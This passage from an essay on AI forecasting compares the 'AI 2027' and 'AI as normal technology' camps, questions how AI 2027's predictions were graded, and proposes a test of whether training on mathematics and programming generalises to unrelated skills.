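The rival camps also agree about much of the near future. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), written by members of both camps, says that existing benchmarks will probably be saturated by 2028 and that AI will still fail at some routine tasks until at least 2029. Such failures in 2028 would therefore be consistent with both views. Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled when people adopted their view after the disappointing release of GPT-5, because one product is weak evidence about how AI will develop over a decade.

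The grading of *AI 2027* also relies on an assumption close to the reductive conception. An overall pace of 65% or 75% makes sense if the world is following the path in the story, but more slowly. The individual results ranged from less than a fifth of the predicted gain on the programming test to revenue ahead of schedule. Results this uneven may mean that the world is on a different path, and an average pace would not show where that path leads.

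Kelly's claim about specialists comes closest to a real test, because it concerns whether one system can be good at many things. In a better test, forecasters from both camps could take a model that its developer is about to train further on mathematics and programming alone, and predict how much it will improve at reading clocks, negotiating and planning a laboratory experiment. If they also agreed on the amount of data and computing power, money and timing couldn't explain the result. The reductive conception predicts sizeable gains in all three skills, while the holistic conception predicts that these gains will shrink quickly as the tasks and settings become less like the training.
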